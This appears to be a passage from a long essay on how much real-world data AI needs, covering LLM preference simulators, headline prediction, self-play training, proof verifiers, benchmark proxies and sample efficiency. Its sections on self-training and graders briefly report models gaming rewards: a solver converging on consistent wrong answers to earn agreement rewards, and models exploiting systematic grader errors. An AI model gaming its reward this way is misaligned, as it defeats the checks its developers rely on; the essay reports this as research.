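The newer model probably explains part of the difference from Peng and colleagues' result. The task may explain another part, because survey answers are a natural guide to other survey answers, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately included new kinds of study. Park and colleagues' simulations did no better than Peng and colleagues' at predicting real choices. In five games played for money, the simulations with interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographic simulations and 0.28 for predicting the group's average for everyone. A two-hour interview apparently reveals little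 about how someone will split money with a stranger.

Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues tested something closer to a recommender. They showed 56 mock social media posts to 1,511 adults in Serbia and asked how they would react, then had 27 language models predict the answers. According to Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, the models were right 70.7% of the time, while always predicting the most common reaction would have been right 79.3% of the time. In a second test, the better models predicted only whether a person would like or dislike a post. The average of their accuracy on likes and their accuracy on dislikes was about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore had some ability to predict who would dislike what, but giving them fuller profiles hardly improved their predictions.

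### Predicting which headline wins

Upworthy's archive of headline tests is useful because it records what readers did, not what they said they would do. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) took 17,681 of these tests, with about four headlines each, and asked models to pick the headline with the highest click rate. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse, and GPT-4 was right 37.9% of the time. Showing GPT-4 two solved examples raised this to 40.0%, but examples with deliberately wrong answers worked almost as well, so GPT-4 had learned little about readers from the examples. An open model with 8 billion parameters reached 46.9% after training on about 12,000 other tests from the archive. People shown pairs of headlines and asked to pick the catchier one did no better than chance, so even a model that perfectly imitated a thoughtful reader might be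 useless at this task.

Models have improved a great deal since then. Jung and An used pairs of headlines whose click rates clearly differed, which makes the task easier. They trained several models on tests from before October 2014 and scored them on 2,892 later pairs, where guessing gets 50%:

| Method | Correct headline |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 53.7% |
| Word-based classifier, trained on clicks | 69.4% |
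| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

Opus 5.5's results show that general knowledge is now enough to predict strangers' clicks with substantial skill, unless the model saw the archive or Upworthy's published winners in training, which Jung and An didn't check. Yet a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on Upworthy readers' clicks easily beat it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only 71.2% when shown the ten most similar solved pairs.

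Question marks account for some of the errors. Headlines with a question mark tended to lose, but Qwen3-8B preferred them when asked, and Opus 5.5 underestimated the penalty by more than half. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, studied the same effect in 417 tests that compared a question with a plain headline. According to Jung and An, unadjusted model predictions recovered 39% of the effect. A language model trained on a lot of marketing advice has probably learned what is supposed to make people click, even where that advice is wrong.

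The advantage of training varied with the kind of behaviour. For 200 new short videos, a model trained on past likes picked the better-liked of two videos 78% of the time, against 58% for Sonnet. Neither approach got far above chance at predicting how long people would watch a video. For news articles, random choice finds the one a reader clicked 22% of the time. Sonnet found it 29% of the time, or 38% when given the reader's past clicks, and a model trained on other readers' clicks did no better. Other readers' records therefore added little when there was a decent history for each reader, but the newcomer to the film service has no history.

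### Preferences that may not exist yet

All of this assumes that people's preferences exist before they encounter a product. Reed, who argues more broadly that AI must enter the economy before it can master most work, suspects that some don't. Millions of people reveal what a product is worth to them by how they behave when they encounter it. Reed argues that this information doesn't exist anywhere until then, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator would have no basis for predicting it.

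Reed calls this a Hayekian point, with some doubt about having understood it, and labels it speculative. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, so no central planner could collect it, whereas prices put it to use. Much of that knowledge already exists in people's heads. Reed makes the stronger claim that the knowledge doesn't exist beforehand, but something that doesn't exist yet can still be predictable. Nobody has an opinion of a sequel that hasn't been filmed, yet fans of the first film will probably want to see it. Reed's argument works only if the new preference depends on things that nobody could observe in advance. Reed's example is the board game Twilight Imperium, in which weeks of planning become worthless within minutes of the start. That shows how hard other players are to predict, but a better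 player would presumably be surprised less often.

The Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, is better evidence. About 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw no download counts. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. Since the worlds had the same songs and similar audiences, their charts should have looked much the same if taste alone decided success.

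The charts differed considerably between worlds. "Lockdown" by 52metro came 26th among the visitors who saw no download counts, but it finished first in one world and 40th in another. The songs that visitors choosing independently ranked best rarely did badly, and those they ranked worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere. When the researchers made the counts more prominent by sorting the songs by downloads, the charts became more unequal and harder to predict.

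So Reed is right about hits. No study of the songs and the listeners could have shown which world would make "Lockdown" number one, because that depended on which songs a few early visitors happened to pick. But the independent listeners' choices contained a stable pattern that a simulator could have tried to learn. A simulator could also have run the market a thousand times and estimated that "Lockdown" had a small chance of coming first. A film service has less need to predict hits than a record company does, since its own home page determines which films get the early views.

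### Chaos

In Music Lab, small accidents grew into large differences. Physicists call a system chaotic if small uncertainties in it grow exponentially, and Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos puts a ceiling on what any intelligence can predict. If the error in a forecast doubles at regular intervals, then:

useful length of forecast = doubling time × log₂ (largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

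If a forecast's error doubles every day and starts at a thousandth of what one can tolerate, the forecast lasts ten days. Measuring everything a thousand times more precisely makes it last twenty days, and another thousandfold improvement makes it last thirty. Measurement can't improve forever, because quantum mechanics forbids perfect precision. After about ten days, weather simulations are already less accurate than the historical average for the place and season.

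That average is still a good forecast. In simple chaotic systems, one can predict the statistics even after losing track of the details, much as a simulator could give the odds for "Lockdown". Heninger and Johnson point out two exceptions: some systems settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start, and in others the statistics drift unpredictably. A market where early leaders attract followers resembles the first, and fashion may resemble the second.

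They also report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how far this affects a whole brain. Chaos may well make it impossible to predict which film someone will choose on a given day, but it matters less for predicting lasting tastes, such as a twenty-year love of horror. Park and colleagues' participants gave the same answers two weeks later about 80% of the time, so a good deal about people is stable enough to predict. Current simulators also make mistakes that have nothing to do with chaos, such as overrating question marks.

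### How accurate a simulator has to be

A simulator can get every number wrong and still put films in a useful order. What matters for ranking is the correlation r between a film's predicted appeal and its real appeal to the viewer. If both follow a bell curve, then:

chance of ordering two films correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

expected gain from showing the top-ranked film = r × expected gain from showing the true favourite

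where the gain is over a film picked at random. With r = 0.2, the simulator orders 56% of pairs correctly and captures a fifth of the possible gain. With r = 0.85, it orders 82% correctly and captures 85%.

Any positive correlation therefore beats shuffling, but a service would also want to beat its other options. A simulator would need a correlation of very roughly 0.25 to match a list of popular titles and 0.75 to match matrix factorization, based on Zielnicki and colleagues' estimates for Netflix. These figures are probably too high, because they rest on the assumption that Netflix's system is perfect.

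The simulator also doesn't have to do the job alone. Ye and colleagues combined their trained headline model with a program that learns from live clicks and gradually sends more traffic to the better headlines. They treat the model's prediction as if it came from 1,000 earlier visitors:

blended click rate = (real clicks + 1,000 × predicted rate) ÷ (real views + 1,000)

If the model predicts 2% and the first 500 views bring five clicks, the estimate is (5 + 20) ÷ 1,500 = 1.7%. After 4,000 views and 40 clicks, it is 1.2%, closer to the observed 1%. The program also calculates a rate from real clicks alone, and adds an uncertainty bonus to both figures so that it keeps trying headlines with little data. It uses the lower total, which limits the effect of a prediction that is far too high.

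Ye and colleagues tested this by generating clicks at the rates Upworthy had recorded. The table shows how many more clicks the combination earned than each part did separately:

| Average views per headline | Gain over the model alone | Gain over live learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 7.0% |
| 400 | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 2.2% |

Live learning began to outperform the model at around 500 views per headline. The model had trained on thousands of Upworthy's other tests, so live learning would presumably outperform a simulator without such data even sooner. On a film service, the titles at the top of the home page might get 500 views in an hour, so the simulator's predictions for them would soon stop being useful. An obscure documentary might take a year to get that many, and until then the simulator's prediction could be the best information the service has.

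## Why do games, mathematics and code need so little outside data?

Unlike a simulated viewer, a chess game that a computer plays against itself is real, so chess is the standard counterexample to the claim that skill requires recorded data. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to beat Stockfish, the previous year's computer chess champion, without training on any human games.

### How AlphaZero learned chess

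Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave a program the rules and a neural network with random parameters. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, but both outputs are useless before training.

To choose a move, AlphaZero searches ahead. It explores 800 continuations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has tried less often. It then picks a move at random, with better odds for the moves that the search tried most. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine who won. Afterwards it adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this error:

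(result − estimated result)² − sum over moves of (search's share × log of network's probability) + penalty for large parameters

The squared term pulls the network's estimates towards the real results, and the sum pulls its move probabilities towards the search's choices. Suppose the network gave two moves 50% each, but the search split its visits between them 80% to 20%. The sum then adds 0.69 to the error, compared with 0.50 if the network had also given the moves 80% and 20%.

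The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone because it examines positions further on in the game. The network therefore learns from a slightly stronger player than itself, and the next search starts from a better network.

AlphaZero needed an enormous amount of data about chess, but it could make all of it by playing against itself. It played 44 million games in nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. Someone who played ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play as many. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match against it, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the rest. AlphaZero also discovered all 12 of the most popular human openings.

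### A model that sets its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to programming. One language model both invents problems and tries to solve them, and a computer checks the answers by running the code.

Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program sorts a list and drops the smallest number, so that [3, 1, 2] becomes [2, 3]. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces [2, 3], or write the program from a few examples. The system accepts a problem only if the program runs without errors and gives the same output twice. The solver earns a reward for each right answer. The proposer earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise:

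proposer's reward = 1 − solver's success rate

The proposer gets a reward of 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right one time in four, so it learns to set problems that are hard but possible.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training that started from this example raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an Alibaba model, from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests. Its average on mathematics tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although all its practice problems were about code. After training, its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected.

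The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to this last stage of training. Alibaba had already trained Qwen on a vast amount of human text and code. A network that started with random parameters, as AlphaZero's did, would almost never write a program that runs, so it would have nothing to learn from. Better starting models gained more. The overall average rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B, which started much weaker, gained only 3.2 points, slightly less than it gained when trained on problems that people had collected.

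### Where self-training stalls

Researchers have since found that this kind of training is fragile. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) repeated it on a small Qwen model, with and without the check on proposed problems. They rewarded the solver either for right answers or just for giving the same answer as in its other attempts. The table shows how often the trained model correctly predicted a program's output. Before training, the model was correct 14% of the time.

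| Solver's reward | Check on problems | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| For right answers | On | 71% |
| For agreeing with itself | On | 67% |
| For right answers | Off | Below 1% |
| For agreeing with itself | Off | Below 1% |

Without the check, the solver rewarded for agreement soon gave the same wrong answers every time and earned nearly the maximum reward. Rewarding correct answers didn't help either, because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output changed between runs, so those problems had no correct answer.

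Even with the check on, progress stopped after about 440 training steps. By then fewer than 1% of the newly proposed problems were usable, mostly because they were too easy or too hard for the solver. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in a model that set itself theorems to prove. The proposer, which invented the theorems, learned to write long, convoluted statements, over 80% of them with conclusions of the form "this or that or that". They were the right difficulty, but the solver learned little from them. The researchers added a "guide", a copy of the original model that scored each invented theorem for clarity and for relevance to a real theorem that the solver had not yet proved. With the guide, a model with 7 billion parameters eventually solved more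 of the real theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each. But when the proposer had neither the guide nor access to the real theorems, its problems did not help the solver at all. The real theorems came from a collection of human mathematics problems, so people had still decided what was worth learning.

A chess program can always play a copy of itself, which is an opponent of the right strength, and the goal is always to win. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that self-training in language, by contrast, stalls because no outside rules limit the questions or establish that a question is difficult.

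### Mathematics in late 2026

AI systems have gone very far in mathematics, where a computer can check each step of an argument. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Nobody yet fully understands the proof, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard remarked in an International Business Times report (2026), but people can know that it is right because the programs have checked it.

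On December 2, Anthropic published Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule for moving the points of a space, here one with infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind must map some smaller part of the space, other than the single point zero, into itself. Claude constructed one that doesn't, so the answer is no. The Lean version is 3,640 lines long, according to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026).

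A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement expresses the problem mathematicians had in mind. CafeF notes that somebody still has to read the statement to make sure it isn't an easier problem. Go Check Yourself (2026) did this in its audit of the proof and found that the statement matched the original problem. It also rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate checkers. Using more than one is sensible because checkers can have bugs. In September, Trail of Bits (2026) showed a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepted because of a flaw that has since been repaired.

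The checker also doesn't supply the ideas. Claude's counterexample started from an OpenAI manuscript on a weaker version of the problem, which Claude read nine days before producing the proof. Anthropic describes an earlier Claude result on the Riemann hypothesis that came from combining several published papers. These systems are less like AlphaZero than the lack of human help with the final proof suggests. They learned mathematics from centuries of human writing, and the checker replaces only the outside data needed to tell whether a new argument works.

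### What these tasks have in common

In games, mathematics and code, the right answer follows from rules the system already has. Someone can therefore write a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, and the system can practise against it as often as its computing power allows. All the uncertainty is about what the system has not yet worked out, rather than what it cannot know, so more thinking can remove it.

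A verifier is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain functions can be reversed, had been open since 1939. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* describes how Alpöge and Claude disproved it in 2026, at least above two dimensions, with a formula that fits in a social media post. Checking the formula takes only algebra. The learner must also succeed sometimes, because if every attempt at a theorem fails, the verifier doesn't show which came closest.

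Most practical tasks meet the condition in part:

| Task | What rules can settle | What takes outside observation |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Which moves are legal and who won | Nothing, except the habits of a particular opponent |
| Proofs | Whether each step follows | Whether the statement is the one people care about |
| Software with tests | Whether it passes the tests | Whether the tests cover what the software is for |
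| Software that users must like | Whether it runs, and how fast | Whether people find it useful or pleasant |
| Drug effects | Whether a proposed molecule is chemically possible | What it does in a patient |
| Driving | Whether the car obeyed the traffic rules in a simulation | What other people on the road will do |
| Recommendation | Whether the films are in the catalogue and suit the viewer's age | Whether this viewer wants to watch them |

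The film service can use rules to check only the parts of a recommendation that hardly matter. A program could generate 44 million home pages overnight, but only the newcomer can tell which ones she likes, and she will look at one or two.

### Self-driving cars and simulators

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have contrasted AlphaZero with self-driving cars. In their comparison, as reported in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, developers of both used a similar process in which the system acts, learns from the results and acts again. AlphaZero needed hours, while the cars needed decades because safety and practical limits slowed each round. AlphaZero could lose millions of games to itself at no cost beyond electricity. A car that learned by crashing would kill people, so companies had to use safety drivers and expand a few streets at a time. Real-world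 driving also happens at the speed of traffic, so a faster computer can't speed it up.

An obvious reply is to build a simulator, where crashes do no damage and time runs faster. AI companies already train models in large numbers of artificial environments, and Tom Davidson of Forethought expects future systems to learn most skills this way, with a little real-world data to check the results. Sceptics say this is circular, because today's models don't understand messy real situations well enough to simulate them, and won't until they have data from those situations. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a robot might practise in worlds generated by a neural network such as DeepMind's Genie. But such a network learns how the world behaves from recordings, so the robot would still depend on outside data.

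Engineers can partly escape the circle that sceptics describe. They can start with a crude simulator, try the result on a few real streets, correct the simulator and repeat. They can also use mechanics to simulate the physical part of driving, since a car's braking distance follows from its speed and the grip of its tyres. Pedestrians' behaviour is much harder to simulate, for the same reasons that simulated film viewers are unreliable.

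A simulator is good enough for training if its errors don't change which behaviour works best. To check this, engineers have to compare its predictions with real events that they didn't use to build it. They also have to test again after training, because a learner that tries millions of strategies tends to find ones that work only in the simulator. For example, if simulated pedestrians always jump out of the way, a self-driving car trained with them learns that it needn't brake. Comparing the simulator with recordings of careful human drivers might never expose this mistake, because those drivers brake before pedestrians have to jump.

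The final test can take a great deal of real data when failures are rare. If a car has a serious crash with probability p in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−np), which falls below 5% when np reaches 3. So, for 95% confidence:

crash-free miles needed = 3 ÷ highest acceptable crash rate

To show that a car has fewer than one serious crash per million miles, its makers need about three million real miles without one. Film recommendations are much easier to test, because a service finds out within minutes whether someone played the film, and a bad recommendation does little harm.

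### When a proxy replaces the verifier

Where no verifier exists, developers often use something easier to measure. Reed's example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Ordinary software tests grade the solutions, although Reed writes that AI does. The underlying study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), found that the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes go in, would reject many solutions that pass these tests.

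METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written them. It also gave them human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR scored the models relative to that figure:

adjusted score = share of AI changes approved ÷ 0.68

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or failed to fix the problem.

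Maintainers in METR's study approved more of the newer models' work, though the improvement may have been slower than on the tests. The results therefore don't support Reed's interpretation that SWE-bench scores can rise without any rise in the number of changes that maintainers accept. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each model had a single attempt with no feedback, so today's models might do considerably better. OpenAI also points out that programmers often write tests for one particular fix, so the tests may reject other valid solutions.

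A model can learn from an imperfect grader. When Pu and colleagues let 20% of the faulty programs through their check, accuracy fell only from 67% to 65%. When they let 40% through, it fell to almost zero. They also cite an experiment on a fixed set of problems where a grader that was wrong up to 15% of the time still gave most of the benefit of an accurate one.

Those errors were random. A grader that makes the same mistake every time is more dangerous, because a model can earn rewards by exploiting it. Qwen3-8B overrated headlines with question marks, so a model trained on its judgments to write headlines would learn to add them, which would raise its score but lose readers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that when a language model acts as the judge, its competence limits what another model can learn from it. If the film service used a language model to grade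 its home pages, it would get pages that the language model rated highly, but it would still have to observe its subscribers to find out whether they liked those pages.

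## How few observations could a better learner manage with?

If the film service has to observe its subscribers, it will want to know how little observation is enough. A friend who knows films can often suggest something good after hearing about two or three favourites, which is encouraging. Current AI systems learn from far more data than people do. If that is because of how they learn, someone may find a method that needs much less.

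### Two hundred million words

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, put numbers on the gap in June 2026. A person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. The leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, which is the top of the range that his own figures give:

10 trillion ÷ 200 million = 50,000

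200 trillion ÷ 200 million = 1,000,000

Forethought also puts the gap at five to six orders of magnitude, or between 100,000 and a million times.

His other example is driving, which a teenager can learn in about 20 hours. Even if we count the teenager's previous 16 years of physical experience as practice, he reckons Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

These comparisons don't hold skill fixed. New teenage drivers crash much more often than experienced ones, and nobody would license robot taxis that crashed as often. A language model also covers some medicine, some tax law and dozens of languages, so part of those trillions of tokens went toward breadth that no adult has.

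Research on how children learn language gives a fairer comparison, because the children and the models learn from similar amounts of language. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tested models on, among other things, whom words like "him" and "himself" can refer to. With about 10 million words of training text, the models beat chance, as four-year-olds do. But they levelled off at about 75% even with 100 million words, whereas children reach 90% by the age of six. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives a range of 100,000 to a million words a month for what children hear, so a six-year-old has heard at most 72 million words, fewer than the 100 million the models had.

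Frank also compared how learning speeds up. Parents of 1,841 children had repeatedly ticked off the words their child could say, and the best-fitting model of their answers was roughly:

odds that a child says a given word = constant × age^κ

If children accumulated evidence at a steady rate, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The estimates were between 10.6 and 13.3, and with κ at 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 2,000. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from a few mentions at the zoo. Small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children showed no such acceleration, and their κ stayed around 1.

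The explanation may be partly that children's brains mature and partly that the words and grammar they already know help them work out new ones, though this kind of statistical fit can't separate the two. If prior knowledge does help, a learner can use a great deal of data to become good at learning and then need very little for each new thing, as the film service would like.

### Evolution, the senses and the size of the brain

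A common objection to Dwarkesh's comparison is that people don't start from nothing, because evolution has shaped them for billions of years. He replies that the genome is too small to contain anything like a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes. (The genome's three billion letters are of four kinds and need only two bits each, so the actual size is closer to 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument.) He thinks evolution found something like the settings and goals of the learning process, and that each person learns the rest.

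So the genome seems to have room for the learning method but not for what the method learns. But evolution found that method by testing an enormous number of animals in the real world, so a child may need few observations partly because its ancestors supplied so many.

He also points out that evolution can't explain why a model already trained on much of the internet still needs so much training to learn a new skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and a model in training may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times.

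The second objection is that we should count everything a person sees, hears and feels. Dwarkesh's estimate of human data then rises to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, and the gap shrinks to very roughly 100 to 10,000 times. He gives this objection little weight because blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. That is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but weaker evidence that the senses together contribute little, because a blind person still hears and touches things.

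The last objection is that the models are too small. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, while a leading model has perhaps 5 trillion parameters, and larger models learn more from the same text. We can calculate the size of this effect.

### What an infinitely large model would save

Researchers score language models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next token. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they went on to build:

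loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. The fitted exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Computing power limits the product of N and D, so a developer has to divide it between a larger model and more text. The division is best when shifting a little computing power from one to the other doesn't improve the result. That happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term, which makes the size term 0.28 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.82 times the data term.

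Now let the model become infinitely large. The size term vanishes, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value without changing the loss. The amount of data can therefore shrink by a factor of:

(1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

Dwarkesh rounds this to about ten. On his figures, making a model 20 times larger would bring it to the size of the brain, and by the same formula that saves a factor of about 4.5.

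The constants are somewhat uncertain, but the conclusion holds under other estimates of them. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data from a published chart and found that the program that fitted the formula had stopped too early. Their exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, give a saving of 7.1 times. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the formula is least accurate when a model is very large or very small for its data. This matters here because the saving is calculated for an infinitely large model. Their correction raises the sum of the two terms to a power, which leaves the formula for the saving unchanged. Their fits to two full sets of training runs give savings of 7.7 and 2.7 times.

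The calculation assumes a model that started with the best division of computing power between model size and training text. Companies often train a smaller model on much more text, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 100 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the original constants give a saving of about 200 times, though most of that comes from undoing the choice of a small model. Dwarkesh's figures for the frontier, five trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, don't suggest such an imbalance. They give 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rule of thumb for the optimum.

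Some of his readers doubt that loss is the right measure. People would be much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so equal loss doesn't mean equal ability. A slightly lower loss might also make a model much better at learning new tasks, though the formula gives no reason to expect this.

### Changing the algorithm

The Chinchilla constants describe one family of neural networks, trained in one way. A different learning algorithm would have its own constants, so the calculation limits what a larger model can achieve but doesn't settle what a better algorithm might achieve. With β = 0.28, halving the data term takes about 12 times as much data. If a new method doubled β, halving the term would take about 3.4 times as much.

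Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for such improvements in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They used only 200 million tokens, about as many as the words Dwarkesh's adult has encountered, but set no limit on computing power. The standard approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model eventually made predictions worse, because the models were fitting the quirks of their training text.

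One remedy was to strengthen the penalty on large numbers, which matrix factorization also uses, to as much as 30 times its usual level. The other was to train several models separately and average their predictions. The researchers estimate that the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much data to match the two remedies combined, even with unlimited computing power. In a separate test on mathematical text, averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens beat a conventionally trained model that used 73 billion.

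Those are large gains from fairly old ideas, but they fall far short of a factor of 50,000. Investors are funding more radical attempts. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reported in January 2026 that Flapping Airplanes had raised $180 million to build systems that learn more like people, possibly without gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction used in nearly all current training. Core Automation, founded by a former OpenAI researcher, wants to build models that need 100 times less data.

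### Examples in the prompt

Perhaps the comparison should start after training has ended. A trained model can still learn from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. One of Dwarkesh's readers considers this a more realistic measure than loss, and suggests that models already learn a new language this way much more efficiently than people do.

Forethought describes in-context learning as far more sample-efficient than training from scratch, but less flexible than human learning and unable to continue for as long. Experimental results are also mixed. Leading models inferred the physics of invented worlds in only some runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 performed much worse than a tiny model trained on clicks, even with solved headline pairs in its prompt.

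This is at least the right comparison for the film service, which can pay once for training on the world's writing about films, however wasteful that training is, and spread the cost over all its customers. But the stranger has to supply her own choices, and they mainly help with predictions about her. She therefore cares about how much the trained system can infer from her first few choices.

### A learner trained on invented tables

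TabPFN is a neural network trained only on synthetic tables to learn from small tables of data. It can, for example, predict whether a patient has a disease from the records of a few hundred earlier patients. In this table, each row is a patient, the columns contain ages and test results, and the last column, the label, records who had the disease.

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described the second version of TabPFN in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025). They wrote a program that invents tables by drawing a random network of causes and effects, sending random numbers through it, and picking some of the results as columns and one as the label. The program then hides some labels, and TabPFN has to predict them from the remaining rows. After training on millions of invented tables, TabPFN became good at the general task of working out how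 a label depends on the other columns.

To use it on real patients, a doctor gives it the labelled rows together with the new patient's row. The network makes its prediction in a single pass and no parameter changes, much as a language model uses examples in a prompt. The prediction approximates this sum:

prediction = sum over possible processes of (probability of the process, given the labelled rows × what that process predicts)

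This resembles Solomonoff induction, with random networks of causes in place of all possible computer programs. Simpler processes also generate more of the invented tables used to train TabPFN. Unlike Solomonoff induction, TabPFN runs in seconds, because it has been trained to approximate an answer that would take far too long to calculate directly.

Hollmann and colleagues found that, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN classified more accurately in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the best earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. In November 2025, the start-up Prior Labs released TabPFN-2.5, which handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. With default settings, it beat XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, on every small or medium-sized classification table in the company's tests.

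So a network can acquire a learning method from invented data alone. But it can't diagnose anyone until somebody supplies labelled rows about real patients, because the invented tables contain general patterns of how tables tend to work and no information about the disease. The designers also drew on the real world when they decided what sort of tables to invent and checked the results on real ones. A follow-up called Real-TabPFN showed that further training on real tables improved the predictions.

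### A learner for tastes

Some recommender systems use part of this idea. Zielnicki and colleagues' Netflix model and RecBase can both handle a new viewer without further fitting, but they were trained to do so on millions of real people's choices. A closer counterpart to TabPFN would train on invented services, with random films, random tastes and mostly empty tables, and learn to fill in the gaps. It would have trouble with the film service's opening day, when the service has only titles and reviews, because invented films have neither.

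Even a perfect learner would need more than one or two answers from the stranger. Suppose the service wants to know how much she likes horror. People's liking for it has variance v, and each answer she gives contains random noise with variance s². If both follow a bell curve, the best possible learner still has this much uncertainty after n answers:

remaining variance = 1 ÷ (1/v + n/s²)

If the noise variance s² equals the variance between people v, half the variance remains after one answer, a fifth after four and a tenth after nine. A learner that knew nothing about people in general and averaged her answers would need five answers to do as well as the perfect learner does with four. Knowing the population is therefore worth one answer here and s²/v answers in general, which helps a lot at first but hardly matters once she has given many answers.

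Horror is only one taste, and how much a few answers reveal depends on how people differ. If there are 20 equally important tastes, five exact answers about separate ones explain a quarter of the variation between people. If the first taste accounts for half the variation, the second for a quarter and so on, exact answers about the first five explain 97%. Real tastes are presumably somewhere in between. A better algorithm can take advantage of the pattern, but it can't change how much people differ.

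### Choosing between learning algorithms

TabPFN's method came from invented tables but also works on medical ones. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects learning algorithms in general to transfer like this. He grants that trained networks transfer poorly, but he cites AlphaZero's algorithm, which learned both chess and Go, and the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Engineers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, a physicist can't step in as a doctor, but the kind of brain that learns physics can also learn medicine, even though it evolved for life on the savanna rather than for either subject.

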